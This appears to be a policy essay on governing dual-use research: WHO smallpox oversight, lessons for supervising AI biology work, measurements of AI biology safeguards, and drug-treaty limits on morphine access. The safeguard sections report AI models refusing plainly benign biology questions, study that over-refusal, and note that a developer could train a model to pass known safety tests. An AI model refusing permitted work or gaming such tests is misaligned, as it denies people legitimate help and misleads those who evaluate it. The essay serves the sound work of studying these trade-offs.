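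Inspections have not always kept to the two-year interval. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* shows that no team visited VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, probably because of the pandemic. Inspectors returned to VECTOR in November 2025 and visited Atlanta in April and May 2026. According to WHO (2026), they found nothing in Atlanta that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan to deal with other findings.

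### Rules for pieces of the virus

A laboratory that makes smallpox tests may need some variola DNA to check that they work, but it doesn't need a virus that can infect anyone. WHO therefore has separate rules for fragments of the genome, which it last revised in 2016. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) summarises the main ones:

- Nobody may genetically engineer variola or try to produce live virus from DNA.
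- No laboratory except the two repositories may hold more than 20% of the genome.
- All research with live virus requires WHO's permission and must take place at one of the repositories.

Anyone who wants to make a variola gene produce its protein also needs permission from the Secretariat. Miller reported in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that the advisory committee had proposed the 20% limit so that laboratories around the world could work with fragments.

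The limit is well drafted because a laboratory can measure what it holds and most diagnostic work falls well below the limit. But these are recommendations, which WHO intends its members to write into their own biosafety rules or laws. A scientist who ignores them in a country that has not done so may not be breaking any law.

### What the research produced

The programme's clearest success is tecovirimat, which American regulators approved in July 2018 as the first drug for treating smallpox. Two other antiviral drugs were in advanced trials by then, and American regulators approved one of them, brincidofovir, in 2021. The programme also contributed to newer vaccines with fewer side effects and to tests that distinguish variola from related viruses.

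Nobody could test the drug tecovirimat on smallpox patients because there were none. Regulators relied mainly on experiments on animals infected with related viruses. Later trials in people with mpox, a related disease, found the drug safe but did not find that it shortened recovery, according to Dagens' *Smallpox eradication left an immunity gap, scientists warn*. The drug could still work against smallpox, but its value in an outbreak can only be estimated.

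The committee's view of how much of this work needed live variola depended on the product. At its first meeting, in December 1999, it wanted work on better vaccines to go ahead without relying on access to the live virus. From 2013 the only new projects it approved were for antiviral drugs. By 2018 most members saw no need for live virus to develop safer vaccines beyond those already approved for study. They were divided over whether diagnostic tests needed it, but most still thought antiviral research did, particularly to get a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat.

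The most useful part of the precedent for anyone drafting an exemption is that the committee asked whether a particular product required the live virus. This produced more informative answers than asking whether variola research is valuable, to which the answer would have been "yes" every time.

### The arguments over destruction

The last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, that held the virus, so supporters of destroying the remaining stocks can point to a real danger in keeping them. Iran, which led the opposition to the American and Russian position in 2011, warned that the stocks might fall into the wrong hands and argued that scientists could make vaccines and drugs without the live virus, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Get to Keep Smallpox Stocks*.

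Critics also complain that the exemption now allows more research than its purpose requires. People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, made on behalf of several campaign groups, noted that WHO's 2011 review had found the research programme close to finished. The number of active projects was rising when it should have been falling towards zero. The groups had no doubt that some needs, such as sequencing, had already been met. WHO's plan for 2020–2023 nevertheless included sequencing 40 samples in Atlanta and 50 at VECTOR.

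The argument for keeping the virus stocks is that smallpox could return. After the attacks of September 2001, the American delegate Kenneth Bernard called the danger of deliberate use "small but growing", CBS News reported. Samples that nobody knows about could also cause an accidental release. In 2014 someone found 16 old vials in an American facility, and six contained live variola. Destroying the two official stocks would not have removed those vials, and a country with better drugs would be safer if more turned up.

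Advances in making DNA have both strengthened and weakened this argument. In 2014 Inger Damon of the CDC and two colleagues argued for more research because synthetic biology made it possible to recreate the virus, as The Scientist reported. If so, destroying the remaining stocks would offer less protection than it once did. But scientists would also lose less, because they could recreate variola if they ever had a compelling need. People who expect an attack tend to emphasise the first point, while those who worry more about the existing stocks can reply with the second.

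According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee has advised by consensus that WHO keep the virus to continue the research agenda, prepare for smallpox, and help prevent and respond to mpox. Preparing for a second antiviral was a reasonable ground for keeping it in 2018, but the current wording is looser. In 1999 the Assembly asked what research governments needed before they could agree to destroy the virus. By 2024 it was enough that research could bring further public health benefit, a test almost any competent project could pass.

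### Rebuilding a virus from ordered DNA

In 2016 Canadian scientists told the committee that they had recreated horsepox, a relative of variola that was thought to be extinct, from pieces of DNA made to order. They said the project had taken six months and $100,000, according to Berger (2024). They published the work in January 2018. They wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, so this was another case of medical research producing knowledge that could also help an attacker.

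*The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) called the experiment "an important Rubicon" that brought the return of smallpox a step closer. That is fair, but it does not mean the remaining steps are easy. The work required advanced training, specialised equipment and knowledge missing from published methods. WHO's experts had already concluded in 2015 that the risk of smallpox returning had grown, and that recreating the virus would become cheaper and might one day be possible in small, poorly protected laboratories.

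WHO's supervision applied to variola, so it did not cover the horsepox experiment, even though the project taught people how to make variola's relatives. Stricter rules for variola alone would not have changed this. Inspectors could have checked both variola repositories, found no problems, and still not known about the experiment.

Controlling the capability therefore means monitoring the supply of DNA as well. Screening requires companies that make DNA to check each order for dangerous sequences and verify the customer before shipping. AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have urged the US government to make screening and record-keeping universal, but the legislation had not passed when Hindustan Times reported on it in late 2026. Screening suits a drafter worried about overbreadth because a biologist who orders harmless DNA loses little more than the time the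 check takes.

### What carries over to AI

AI is more like smallpox after the horsepox experiment than smallpox in 1999. More than two organisations hold powerful models, and a company can't show that it has destroyed every copy of one. Smallpox no longer occurs in nature, but any company with enough chips, data and skill can train a model as good as a restricted one. An international body that guarded a single dangerous model would therefore protect people only until a competitor trained an equivalent.

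The body should therefore supervise certain kinds of work, whichever model people use, and it would have to choose very few. WHO's system handled ten projects at two laboratories in 2018, and it could not have handled the many thousands of people who ask a chatbot about biology. Suitable kinds would include training a model on data about what makes pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural strains, and running a leading model with all its biological safeguards turned off to see whether it can help design a weapon. Company access programmes and national regulators could deal with the rest.

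For that small category, the *need test* carries over best. Suppose an institute wants a model trained on the restricted data to help it develop an antiviral drug. The reviewers would ask whether a public model could do the job, then whether a limited tool could, such as one that ranks possible drugs but does not propose changes to the virus. They should approve the full model only if neither would work. They would also have to repeat the questions often, because a public model released six months later might make the exception unnecessary.

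*Named hosts* also carry over, though less completely, because a thief could copy a model without anything going missing. Variola researchers have to travel to Atlanta or Koltsovo, but AI researchers could use a declared data centre remotely, which would make access easier for scientists in poorer countries.

*Outside inspection* would have to cover access and session logs instead of airlocks and protective suits, and inspectors would also need to test whether the safeguards match what the host declared. Staff from each smallpox repository can observe the other's inspection, which is worth copying because a specialist from a competing laboratory is more likely to notice something odd. Competing companies have more secrets to protect than two public laboratories, so they might more readily accept observers from another government's AI institute.

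*Periodic renewal* needs fixing before anyone copies it. Each permission should end on a fixed date unless the host shows people without a stake in the project that the work is still necessary. The host could have a short period to finish experiments, so that a late committee meeting wouldn't ruin a vaccine trial. The five years between the Assembly's reviews in 2024 and 2029 would be far too long for AI, because Anthropic released three versions of Fable 5 within a few months in 2026.

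An AI agreement should also include a duty like WHO's to share results with all members. Governments that suspect that safety rules keep technology from them have more reason to support a restriction if they receive the vaccines and drugs from the exempted work. Smallpox is a partial example, since WHO holds 2.8 million doses of vaccine in Switzerland for emergencies and four countries had pledged another 27 million by 2019.

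### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the government's description, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the Lab will use leading AI models to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. This is a different job from international supervision of dangerous work. The Lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will also take part.

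The Lab is closer to VECTOR or the CDC than to the committee that supervises them. Approved people will use powerful models there for protective work, so it could become a good named host. The announcement does not give it authority to review other laboratories' projects, inspect companies or report to an international assembly. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted that details of its remit and operations had yet to emerge, so some of this may change.

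The Lab's funding would make it a poor judge of the companies. Two developers whose models it will use have promised two-thirds of its initial £300 million, much of it in credits that have no value elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models and received another £120 million in the same package, is a more suitable source of inspectors. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes a British strategy of acting as an "honest broker" on AI. That role would be more convincing if one institution used the restricted models and another checked how it used them.

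### Is an international agreement realistic?

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismissed calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, he set out three conditions for success. The main powers must see the same threat and agree that it needs action, and only a few countries must be involved in the negotiations. He thinks China and Russia are unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, and that the United Nations has too many members to be a good place to start.

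He also warns that governments may negotiate in bad faith. In talks on conventional weapons, he recalls, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. A negotiator could do the same with a threshold based on test scores by setting it just above the score of his own country's best model. Supervision based on the kind of work would help somewhat, because Chinese and American laboratories would need permission for the same project even if one had a better model.

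Lewis is less persuasive about the threat. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. He leaves out the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. He also points out that a weapon may infect the attacker, which is a good reason for a government to hold back but would not necessarily stop someone willing to die.

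He is probably right that a broad, binding treaty won't come soon, and the US government has said publicly that it doesn't want one. But supervision can begin with much less, as it did with smallpox. Resolution 52.10 was not a treaty, and the rules on DNA are only recommendations. Governments also didn't have to agree on whether to destroy the virus. Most of those that answered WHO's survey wanted to destroy it, the two holders kept it, and both sides accepted a procedure for deciding what anyone could do with it in the meantime. The arrangement also comes close to meeting Lewis's third condition, since a large assembly set the terms but only two governments had to open their laboratories.

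WHO supervision has also continued through serious political conflict. The inspections of 2014 and 2015, which staff from each side attended as observers, followed Russia's annexation of Crimea. WHO's team visited VECTOR in 2025, during the war in Ukraine, and Atlanta in 2026, a few months after the American withdrawal from WHO was due to take effect.

Smallpox was an easier case in one respect, because neither host country was earning billions from the virus or expected it to decide which country would lead the world economy. Governments will find it much harder to let foreigners examine their best AI models, which is another reason to keep the supervised category small. Two governments could start before agreeing on a ban, with each declaring one laboratory and letting the other's specialists observe an inspection there.

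## Measuring what the ban blocks by mistake

A company with millions of customers can't read every question about biology the way WHO's reviewers can read every proposal for work on live smallpox virus, so it leaves most decisions to automated safeguards. A safeguard can mistakenly block a legitimate request (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a miss).

A test has to count both misses (harmful requests the model answers) and false positives (legitimate requests it refuses), because a model can eliminate misses by refusing everything or false positives by refusing nothing.

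### BioTIER

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published a test of this kind in July 2026. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of prompts, 542 in all, which 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand.

| Tier | Prompts | Example of a topic | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Evading the screening of DNA orders | Only people who test safeguards |
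| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | General methods for engineering viruses | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary laboratory techniques, basic questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

For general users, a model should therefore refuse 398 of the prompts and answer 144. The researchers gave each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers. Three smaller AI models then judged whether each response contained what the user had asked for. An answer with a warning still counted as an answer. Responses that gave only vague or related information counted as refusals.

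Of the 52 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most restricted prompts (96.4%) but answered the fewest benign ones (76.3%). DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the restricted prompts and answered nearly all the benign ones. Mistral's models refused about 10% of the restricted prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, often because they had few safeguards.

Results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that a model can refuse more restricted prompts with little effect on how it handles benign ones. Between May and July 2026, its refusals of restricted prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on benign prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. But Gemini started from a low refusal rate. The Claude models that refused over 90% of the restricted prompts answered between 76% and 89% of the benign ones, so reaching that level may mean refusing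 more benign prompts.

### What the scores leave out

Most of Sonnet's mistakes in the benign tier were in themes deliberately close to the boundary, such as general questions about biosafety or bioweapons. Ten of the tier's 24 themes are of this kind. A nurse or a schoolteacher asking about ordinary biology would therefore probably meet far fewer refusals than the roughly one in four that Sonnet's 76.3% suggests.

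A virologist might get far more refusals. The test counts a refusal as correct for all 149 prompts in the middle tier, although SecureBio thinks verified researchers should get answers to them. A model could score perfectly and still be useless for developing a vaccine. To measure the harm to medicine, a regulator would need to rerun the middle-tier prompts from vetted accounts and count refusals as errors.

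A high refusal rate is also weak evidence that a model prevents harm. Marshall and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were accurate or useful, and they didn't try jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) examined the biological sequences that models produce. Excluding models that refused nearly everything, it found that models that refused more often also tended to produce more functionally harmful output. This is probably because models with more biological skill refuse more requests but produce more harmful sequences when they comply.

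Attackers can also choose their model. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, so someone Claude refused could usually get an answer there, though perhaps a worse one. Even the four models that refused most shared a weakness. A single theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons, accounted for 42–45% of their misses.

Dangerous requests are also easiest for a safeguard to catch when they are stated in plain words. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested models on 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard. The models refused a significant share of the routine tasks but missed many of the concealed hazards. According to the paper, refusals depend more on the wording of a request than on the biology. A safeguard may block a harmless task because of a keyword but miss a hazard in an attached protein structure file. This is close to the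 worst combination for someone drafting a ban, because honest scientists use the technical terms that a careful attacker avoids.

### Scores that change after release

Gemini and two other models changed between May and July. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on restricted prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8, the fourth model that the researchers retested, did not change.

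SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, while its refusals of restricted prompts stayed near 99%. In the same period, Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80%. Both changes came from the filters around the models.

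The Opus result is encouraging because it suggests that a developer can remove many false positives in a week without letting much more through. It is also a sign of how broad the filters had become, since even at 56.7%, Opus 5.5 answered a smaller share of the benign prompts than any of the 52 models in the July paper. If a regulator had certified either model in early October, its figures would have been out of date a month later.

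### Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When the company launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it extended the block to most of biology and chemistry, and passed the blocked requests to its older Opus 4.8 model. Anthropic said it was worried about well-resourced attackers who wanted help with risky research, and that its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy.

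Anthropic said the safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Both figures can be right, because most sessions involve neither subject. But a regulator who saw only the first figure could approve a rule that shut out an entire profession.

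The safeguards blocked some plainly harmless questions. After Fable 5 returned from its export-control shutdown in July, users posted screenshots of it refusing to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly or to list the main unanswered questions in cancer research, as NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reported. The notice shown to users described the safeguards as "intentionally broad". Screenshots from angry customers are a poor sample, but these fit the outside measurement. Some users' sessions also stopped in the middle of a task, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

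Over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In August it announced that biology *fallbacks*, cases where a weaker model answers instead, had dropped by about 85% in its testing. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted.

The 85% drop in fallbacks is a real improvement for patients and students, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes. If 100 fallbacks fell to 15, some of the 15 would be requests that Anthropic means to block, and others would be mistakes. Anthropic also didn't publish a figure for how often the new classifier misses content it should catch. It said only that it had verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

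Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. It still blocks most biology research.

### The safety margin

Anthropic blocked many harmless requests on purpose, because a classifier can't measure exactly how dangerous a request is and attackers disguise what they want. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and openly dangerous ones score above 70. A disguise might bring a dangerous request down to 50. If the company blocks everything above 45, it catches the disguised request, but it also blocks every honest question that scores between 45 and 70. Anthropic calls a band like this, where it blocks requests that are very likely benign, a *safety margin*.

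The company sets a wider margin when it thinks a miss could do more damage. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, which was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, and accepted that it would keep blocking some benign uses.

A developer can reduce false positives by narrowing the margin, which lets more disguised requests through, or by training a classifier that tells similar requests apart more reliably. Anthropic says its August classifier had become better at telling them apart. Either change would reduce the number of fallbacks, so anyone checking the claim would need to test the same disguised requests on the old and new versions.

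### The critics and the company's reply

An anonymous biologist criticized the launch safeguards in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on cremieux.xyz. The biologist's main fear was that governments would copy the safeguards. If every new model had to meet the same standard, the biologist argued, people would lose help with personal health problems and undergraduate coursework, and models might refuse every request from a user with a history of interest in biology.

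The post also argues that all technology is dual use, so anyone who wants to restrict a tool has to show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits. It says that Anthropic hadn't shown this, and that Chinese models would make the same abilities available in under a year anyway. I think it's fair to demand this evidence, especially for a law. The point about Chinese models is weaker for a catastrophic risk, since a year's delay could help a lot if defenders use it to prepare.

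The author also argues that slow experiments, not a shortage of clever reasoning, hold biology back. This works against the post's conclusion because, although it would make AI less useful to someone building a weapon, it would also mean that scientists lose less when a safeguard sends them to a weaker model.

Anthropic argues that a broad classifier let it release Fable 5 while it worked on a narrower one, and that waiting for the narrower one would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". This defence is persuasive in the case of most customers. Programmers got the new model sooner, and biologists who got answers from Opus 4.8 instead were no worse off than if Anthropic had not released Fable 5.

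Defending a block as temporary doesn't work for a treaty, because a temporary block is much easier to justify if the people who imposed it can lift it quickly. Anthropic took about two months to correct its worst errors, whereas governments took four years to fix the Wassenaar Arrangement's wording on intrusion software.

### Ten attackers in a million requests

Attackers are rare, which makes a hidden location weak evidence of malice and also causes a problem for classifiers. In a hypothetical example, 10 out of a million biology requests are malicious, and a classifier detects 95% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests.

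*correct blocks: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5*

*wrongful blocks: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000*

Only about one blocked request in 1,050 is malicious. If the developer reduces the false positive rate to 0.1%, wrongful blocks fall to about 1,000, and about one blocked request in 106 is malicious. Perfect detection would stop only 0.5 more attacks on average.

The 9.5 figure also overstates safety, because an attacker who gets blocked can rephrase the request and try again, whereas a student may give up. But the company has a reason to review an account that keeps triggering the classifier, and a count of single requests leaves this out.

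### When a wrongful block is worth it

Ten thousand wrongful blocks may still be a reasonable price for stopping nine or ten attackers. It depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is malicious, *B* the benefit lost when the safeguard blocks a legitimate request, and *H* the expected harm when it answers a malicious one. Blocking costs *(1 − p)B* on average, and answering costs *pH*. Blocking is therefore better when

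*pH > (1 − p)B*

Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p(B + H) > B*, so the break-even probability is

*p = B / (B + H)*

A safeguard should block requests that are more likely than this to be malicious, and answer the others.

When Fable 5 sends a question to Opus, the user loses only the difference in value between the two models' answers, so *B* is that difference. It may be close to zero for a question about a blood test and large for the design of a drug. *H* is the harm a pandemic would do, multiplied by the chance that a given answer leads to one that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

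Suppose *B* is $10 and the disaster would cost $10 trillion. The table shows how the decision changes with the chance that answering one malicious request causes the disaster. All of these numbers are invented too.

| Chance of disaster | *H* | Break-even probability | Classifier with 1% false positives | Classifier with 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 million | About 1 in a million | Worth it | Worth it |
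| 1 in a billion | $10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | Just fails | Worth it |
| 1 in 100 billion | $100 | 1 in 11 | Not worth it | Not worth it |

In the middle row, both classifiers prevent $95,000 of expected harm, but the less accurate one costs legitimate users about $100,000 and the more accurate one costs them $10,000.

In the top row, *H* is so large that blocking all biology requests would be better than blocking none, because one request in 100,000 is malicious, ten times the break-even probability. But a total ban would still be worse than using the classifier. The classifier with 1% false positives lets through roughly 990,000 requests, of which an average of 0.5 are malicious, or about one in two million. That is below the break-even probability, so the company should answer them.

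Nobody knows which row of the table is right. The chances differ by a factor of 100,000, and neither the small laboratory trial of novices nor Anthropic's unpublished assessments of uplift comes close to settling the question. Someone who is free to choose any value for *H* can justify any ban. *B* is also uncertain, because a few of the blocked requests might have led to an important drug, so an average of $10 could be much too low.

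Still, the formula rules out blocking some questions, because *H* depends on what the user asks. Even a terrorist gets no closer to a weapon by learning how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, so the possible harm from a pandemic is no reason to block that question. Blocking it is justified only if the classifier can't yet tell it from a more dangerous one, and that should be temporary. Virology questions are much harder to decide because *H* and *B* are probably both high. Vetting users helps there because it lowers *p*.

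### Testing before and after the rule takes effect

A developer can measure false positives by running the safeguard for a few weeks before it takes effect, recording what it would have blocked while existing protections stay in place. Specialists would then read a random sample of the flagged requests and a random sample of all requests. As with unlearning, the developer should report results separately for each field.

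The samples need to be large. A safeguard that wrongly blocks none of 144 benign requests could still have a false positive rate of about 2%. By the usual rule of thumb, testers need about 3,000 legitimate requests with no wrongful blocks to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Testers can therefore use BioTIER's 144 benign prompts to detect a badly overbroad safeguard, but not to distinguish the two classifiers in the example above.

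Silent running is nearly useless for measuring how often a safeguard misses dangerous requests. If 10 requests in a million are malicious, a reviewer who reads 10,000 requests will probably find none. Testers therefore have to write dangerous requests themselves, including disguised ones, and try them on the safeguard in a secure setting. They should keep some of these requests secret, because a developer that knows the test can train its model to pass.

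Once the rule is in force, an outside body should repeat both tests on dates the developer doesn't know in advance, and after any change to the filters. It should also review a sample of real blocks and give users a simple way to contest a block. Complaints alone will miss a lot. A virologist who has had 20 requests refused may stop asking, which reduces the number of wrongful blocks without improving the safeguard. A regulator could detect this by asking laboratories every year what work they have given up trying to do with AI.

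## When an exemption exists only on paper: medicines under drug control

Drug treaties have allowed doctors to use morphine since before the Second World War, but doctors in many countries rarely order it, so official records show little demand and no shortage. Similarly, a virologist who stops asking an AI model for help no longer appears in the complaint figures.

### What the treaties promise and what they require

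The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 consolidated half a century of earlier treaties, according to Boister in *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*. Its preamble, as printed in the United Nations' *Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (2013), calls the medical use of these drugs "indispensable for the relief of pain and suffering". Article 4 requires members to limit drugs "exclusively to medical and scientific purposes". This limit is compatible with the preamble because it exempts medical use. But the limit is a duty, while the preamble only states a belief, and no article obliges a government to buy any morphine.

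Each year, governments tell the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) how much of each drug they expect to need. If a government sends no estimate, the Board makes one. The estimate then becomes a limit. If a country makes and imports more than its estimates and exports justify, the Board deducts the excess from the following year's allowance. A government that runs short can send a supplementary estimate at any time.

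The convention also controls each shipment. Suppose a cancer hospital in Zambia needs morphine from a British manufacturer:

1. A licensed Zambian importer asks its government for an import certificate, which the government should issue only if the country's estimate has room.
2. The manufacturer shows the certificate to the British authorities, who issue an export authorisation for that shipment. It states the drug, the quantity, both companies and a deadline.
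3. One copy travels with the morphine and another goes to the Zambian government.
4. When the morphine arrives, the Zambian government writes down how much it received and returns the form to Britain.
5. Both governments report the trade to the Board every quarter.

The hospital must keep records for at least two years, and a patient who collects the drug from a pharmacy needs a prescription.

A second treaty, the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, covers sedatives, stimulants and hallucinogens. Its schedules run in a different order from the first treaty's, which can be confusing at first.

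| Schedule | 1961 Convention | 1971 Convention |
|---|---|---|
| I | Full controls: morphine, fentanyl | Strictest: LSD, psilocybin |
| II | Lighter rules for pharmacies: codeine | Amphetamine, methylphenidate |
| III | Mixtures that people are unlikely to abuse | Some barbiturates |
| IV | Schedule I drugs that may need extra restrictions: heroin | Lightest: diazepam, phenobarbital |

The 1971 treaty doesn't impose a ceiling based on annual estimates. Its preamble says that governments should not unduly restrict medical and scientific access.

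### How much reaches patients

In 2017 the Lancet Commission on palliative care and pain relief, led by Felicia Knaul, reported that the world distributed about 299 tonnes of medical opioids a year, measured as morphine. Low-income countries received about 0.1 tonnes, or one gram in every 3,000. The commission estimated that closing the worldwide shortfall would cost $145 million a year if every country paid the lowest prices that some rich countries did.

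WHO's guideline on controlled medicines (2025) cites an estimate that 59.4% of the global need for pain medication to prevent serious suffering went unmet in 2018. The shortfall was under 2% in high-income countries and 98% in low-income ones.

The newest figures are better, though still very unequal. According to UNODC's *Availability of pharmaceutical opioids for medical use by region*, a page from the UN's drugs office, availability per person in low- and middle-income countries rose by 263% between 2015 and 2024. In high-income countries it fell by 15%. Poorer countries still had less than 6% as much per person as rich ones, but the same figures imply that in 2015 they had less than

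*6% × 0.85 ÷ 3.63 ≈ 1.4%*

This may overstate the progress in pain relief, because the total includes opioids for other purposes. Opioids used only as painkillers made up 29% of medical consumption in 2024, according to UNODC's *Availability of controlled pharmaceutical opioids for medical use*, and their availability worldwide had fallen by a third since 2012. For pain relief and palliative care, supply per person was 96% lower in poorer countries than in rich ones, according to Health Policy Watch's *Half a million dead, one in twelve treated*.

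### How much of this is the fault of drug control

Poverty and drug control both limit access to morphine. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much each contributes, but a few comparisons help to narrow it down.

INCB (2026) says the disparity may come from national estimates that don't reflect medical needs, and that a shortage of raw material is not the cause. India is one of the world's few large legal growers of opium, yet South Asia has the lowest lawful consumption of opioid painkillers of any region, according to the UN Information Service in Vienna.

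India also provides the best evidence against regulation. In 1985 it passed a narcotics law with a minimum sentence of ten years for many offences, and states added complicated licensing rules. By 1997 the country's medical use of morphine had fallen by about 97%, to 18 kilograms. India still had opium and knew how to treat cancer throughout those years, so the law is by far the most likely cause. Rules this strict also seem to have been unnecessary. Rajagopal, Joranson and Gilson reported in *The Lancet* in 2001 that a clinic in Kerala had given oral morphine to 1,723 outpatients over two years without finding any misuse or diversion. But the Indian law was harsher than the convention required, so the case is better evidence about national rules than about the treaty.

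The shortage of epilepsy medicines suggests that weak health systems also limit access a great deal. Phenobarbital is cheap and in the least restrictive schedule of the 1971 treaty, and estimates of need don't cap its supply. Yet WHO estimated in 2019 that 75% of people with epilepsy in low- and middle-income countries lacked the medicines they needed. Many epilepsy medicines aren't under international control, so drug control can't explain the whole shortage.

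In a 2014 INCB survey, governments named lack of training and fear of addiction as obstacles more often than burdensome regulation. But governments are poor judges of their own regulations. The causes also overlap, because a medical school has little reason to teach students to use a drug that local hospitals don't stock.

WHO says that in poorer countries the gap between need and access is wider for many psychoactive medicines than for other treatments, and that the treaties, or the way governments interpret them, may be responsible. That extra gap is probably the fairest measure of the harm from drug control. Supplies in poorer countries more than tripled in nine years while the treaty stayed the same, so national practice seems to matter more than the treaty text. WHO strongly recommends that governments base their estimates on medical need, but it acknowledges that little good research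 exists and rates the evidence for this recommendation as "very low certainty".

### How a lawful use disappears

Morphine can become unavailable without anyone deciding to ban it, because officials are more likely to be blamed when it goes missing than when patients go without it. If two kilograms disappear, the police and the newspapers will want to know who signed the papers, but probably nobody will question the official when 2,000 patients die in pain, because the patients were already dying.

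The convention has a similar bias. If a country seriously endangers the treaty's aims, which in principle include supplying medicine, the Board can demand an explanation. But the Board's strongest measure is to recommend that other countries stop trading drugs with that country, which would be poorly suited to fixing a shortage of morphine.

The official therefore has good reason to keep the estimate low. Imagine a country where 10,000 dying patients a year each need 60 milligrams of morphine a day for 90 days:

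*10,000 × 60 mg × 90 = 54 kg*

Few hospitals stock morphine, so the country used only 2 kilograms last year. The official adds 10% to be safe and submits an estimate of 2.2 kilograms, which is enough for about 400 patients. If the hospitals use 2.1 kilograms, the country appears to have met its needs.

This also affects the world totals. In a February 2026 press release on the website of the United Nations in Ukraine, INCB described supplies of pain medicine as sufficient for requirements "as reported by Governments". It also said that many countries still had difficulty obtaining medicines containing morphine. Both statements can be true if governments report less than their actual need.

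Doctors make a similar calculation when they choose a painkiller. A doctor who prescribes morphine may need a special licence and forms, and may face prison if an inspector thinks the dose was too high. Prescribing paracetamol carries none of these requirements or risks, even if the patient has bone cancer. In its guideline, WHO asks governments not to let prescription monitoring expose doctors or patients to unwarranted scrutiny, and to give legal protection to patients who possess medicines they need.

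Small orders then drive suppliers away. Suppose the paperwork for a shipment of any size costs a manufacturer $2,000. That adds 4 cents a gram to an order of 50 kilograms, but $4 a gram to an order of half a kilogram. The patient in the example needs 5.4 grams, so the paperwork adds about 22 cents to the cost of their morphine in the large market and nearly $22 in the small one. If the manufacturer stops selling to the small country, its hospitals use less morphine, and next year's estimate falls again.

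An employee who vets researchers for an AI company is in much the same position as the official. The employee's career could end if they approve one terrorist, but they may face no consequences for refusing 50 honest virologists, some of them in countries the company barely serves.

### Research on the most restricted drugs

The 1971 treaty confines Schedule I substances to scientific and "very limited medical purposes". Only authorised people may use them, in institutions that a government controls or has specifically approved. A drug is in Schedule I partly because it has little proven medical value, but proving its value takes clinical trials, which the schedule makes slower and more expensive.

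Nutt, King and Nichols complained in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2013 that such rules had held back neuroscience and new psychiatric treatments. In Britain at the time, hospitals could stock heroin as a painkiller but needed a special licence to hold psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. Several groups have since tested psilocybin for depression, so the burden wasn't prohibitive. But a well-funded company can wait a year for a licence more easily than a doctoral student can.

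WHO now advises governments to ensure that scheduling does not impede ethically approved clinical research. The United States tried to do this in the HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025. The act permanently placed a whole family of fentanyl-like chemicals in Schedule I, the strictest American schedule, but it also simplified registration for some researchers who study Schedule I drugs. Helping researchers in the same law as the ban is better than promising to help them later, because they have the least influence once the ban has passed.

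### The dispute over ketamine

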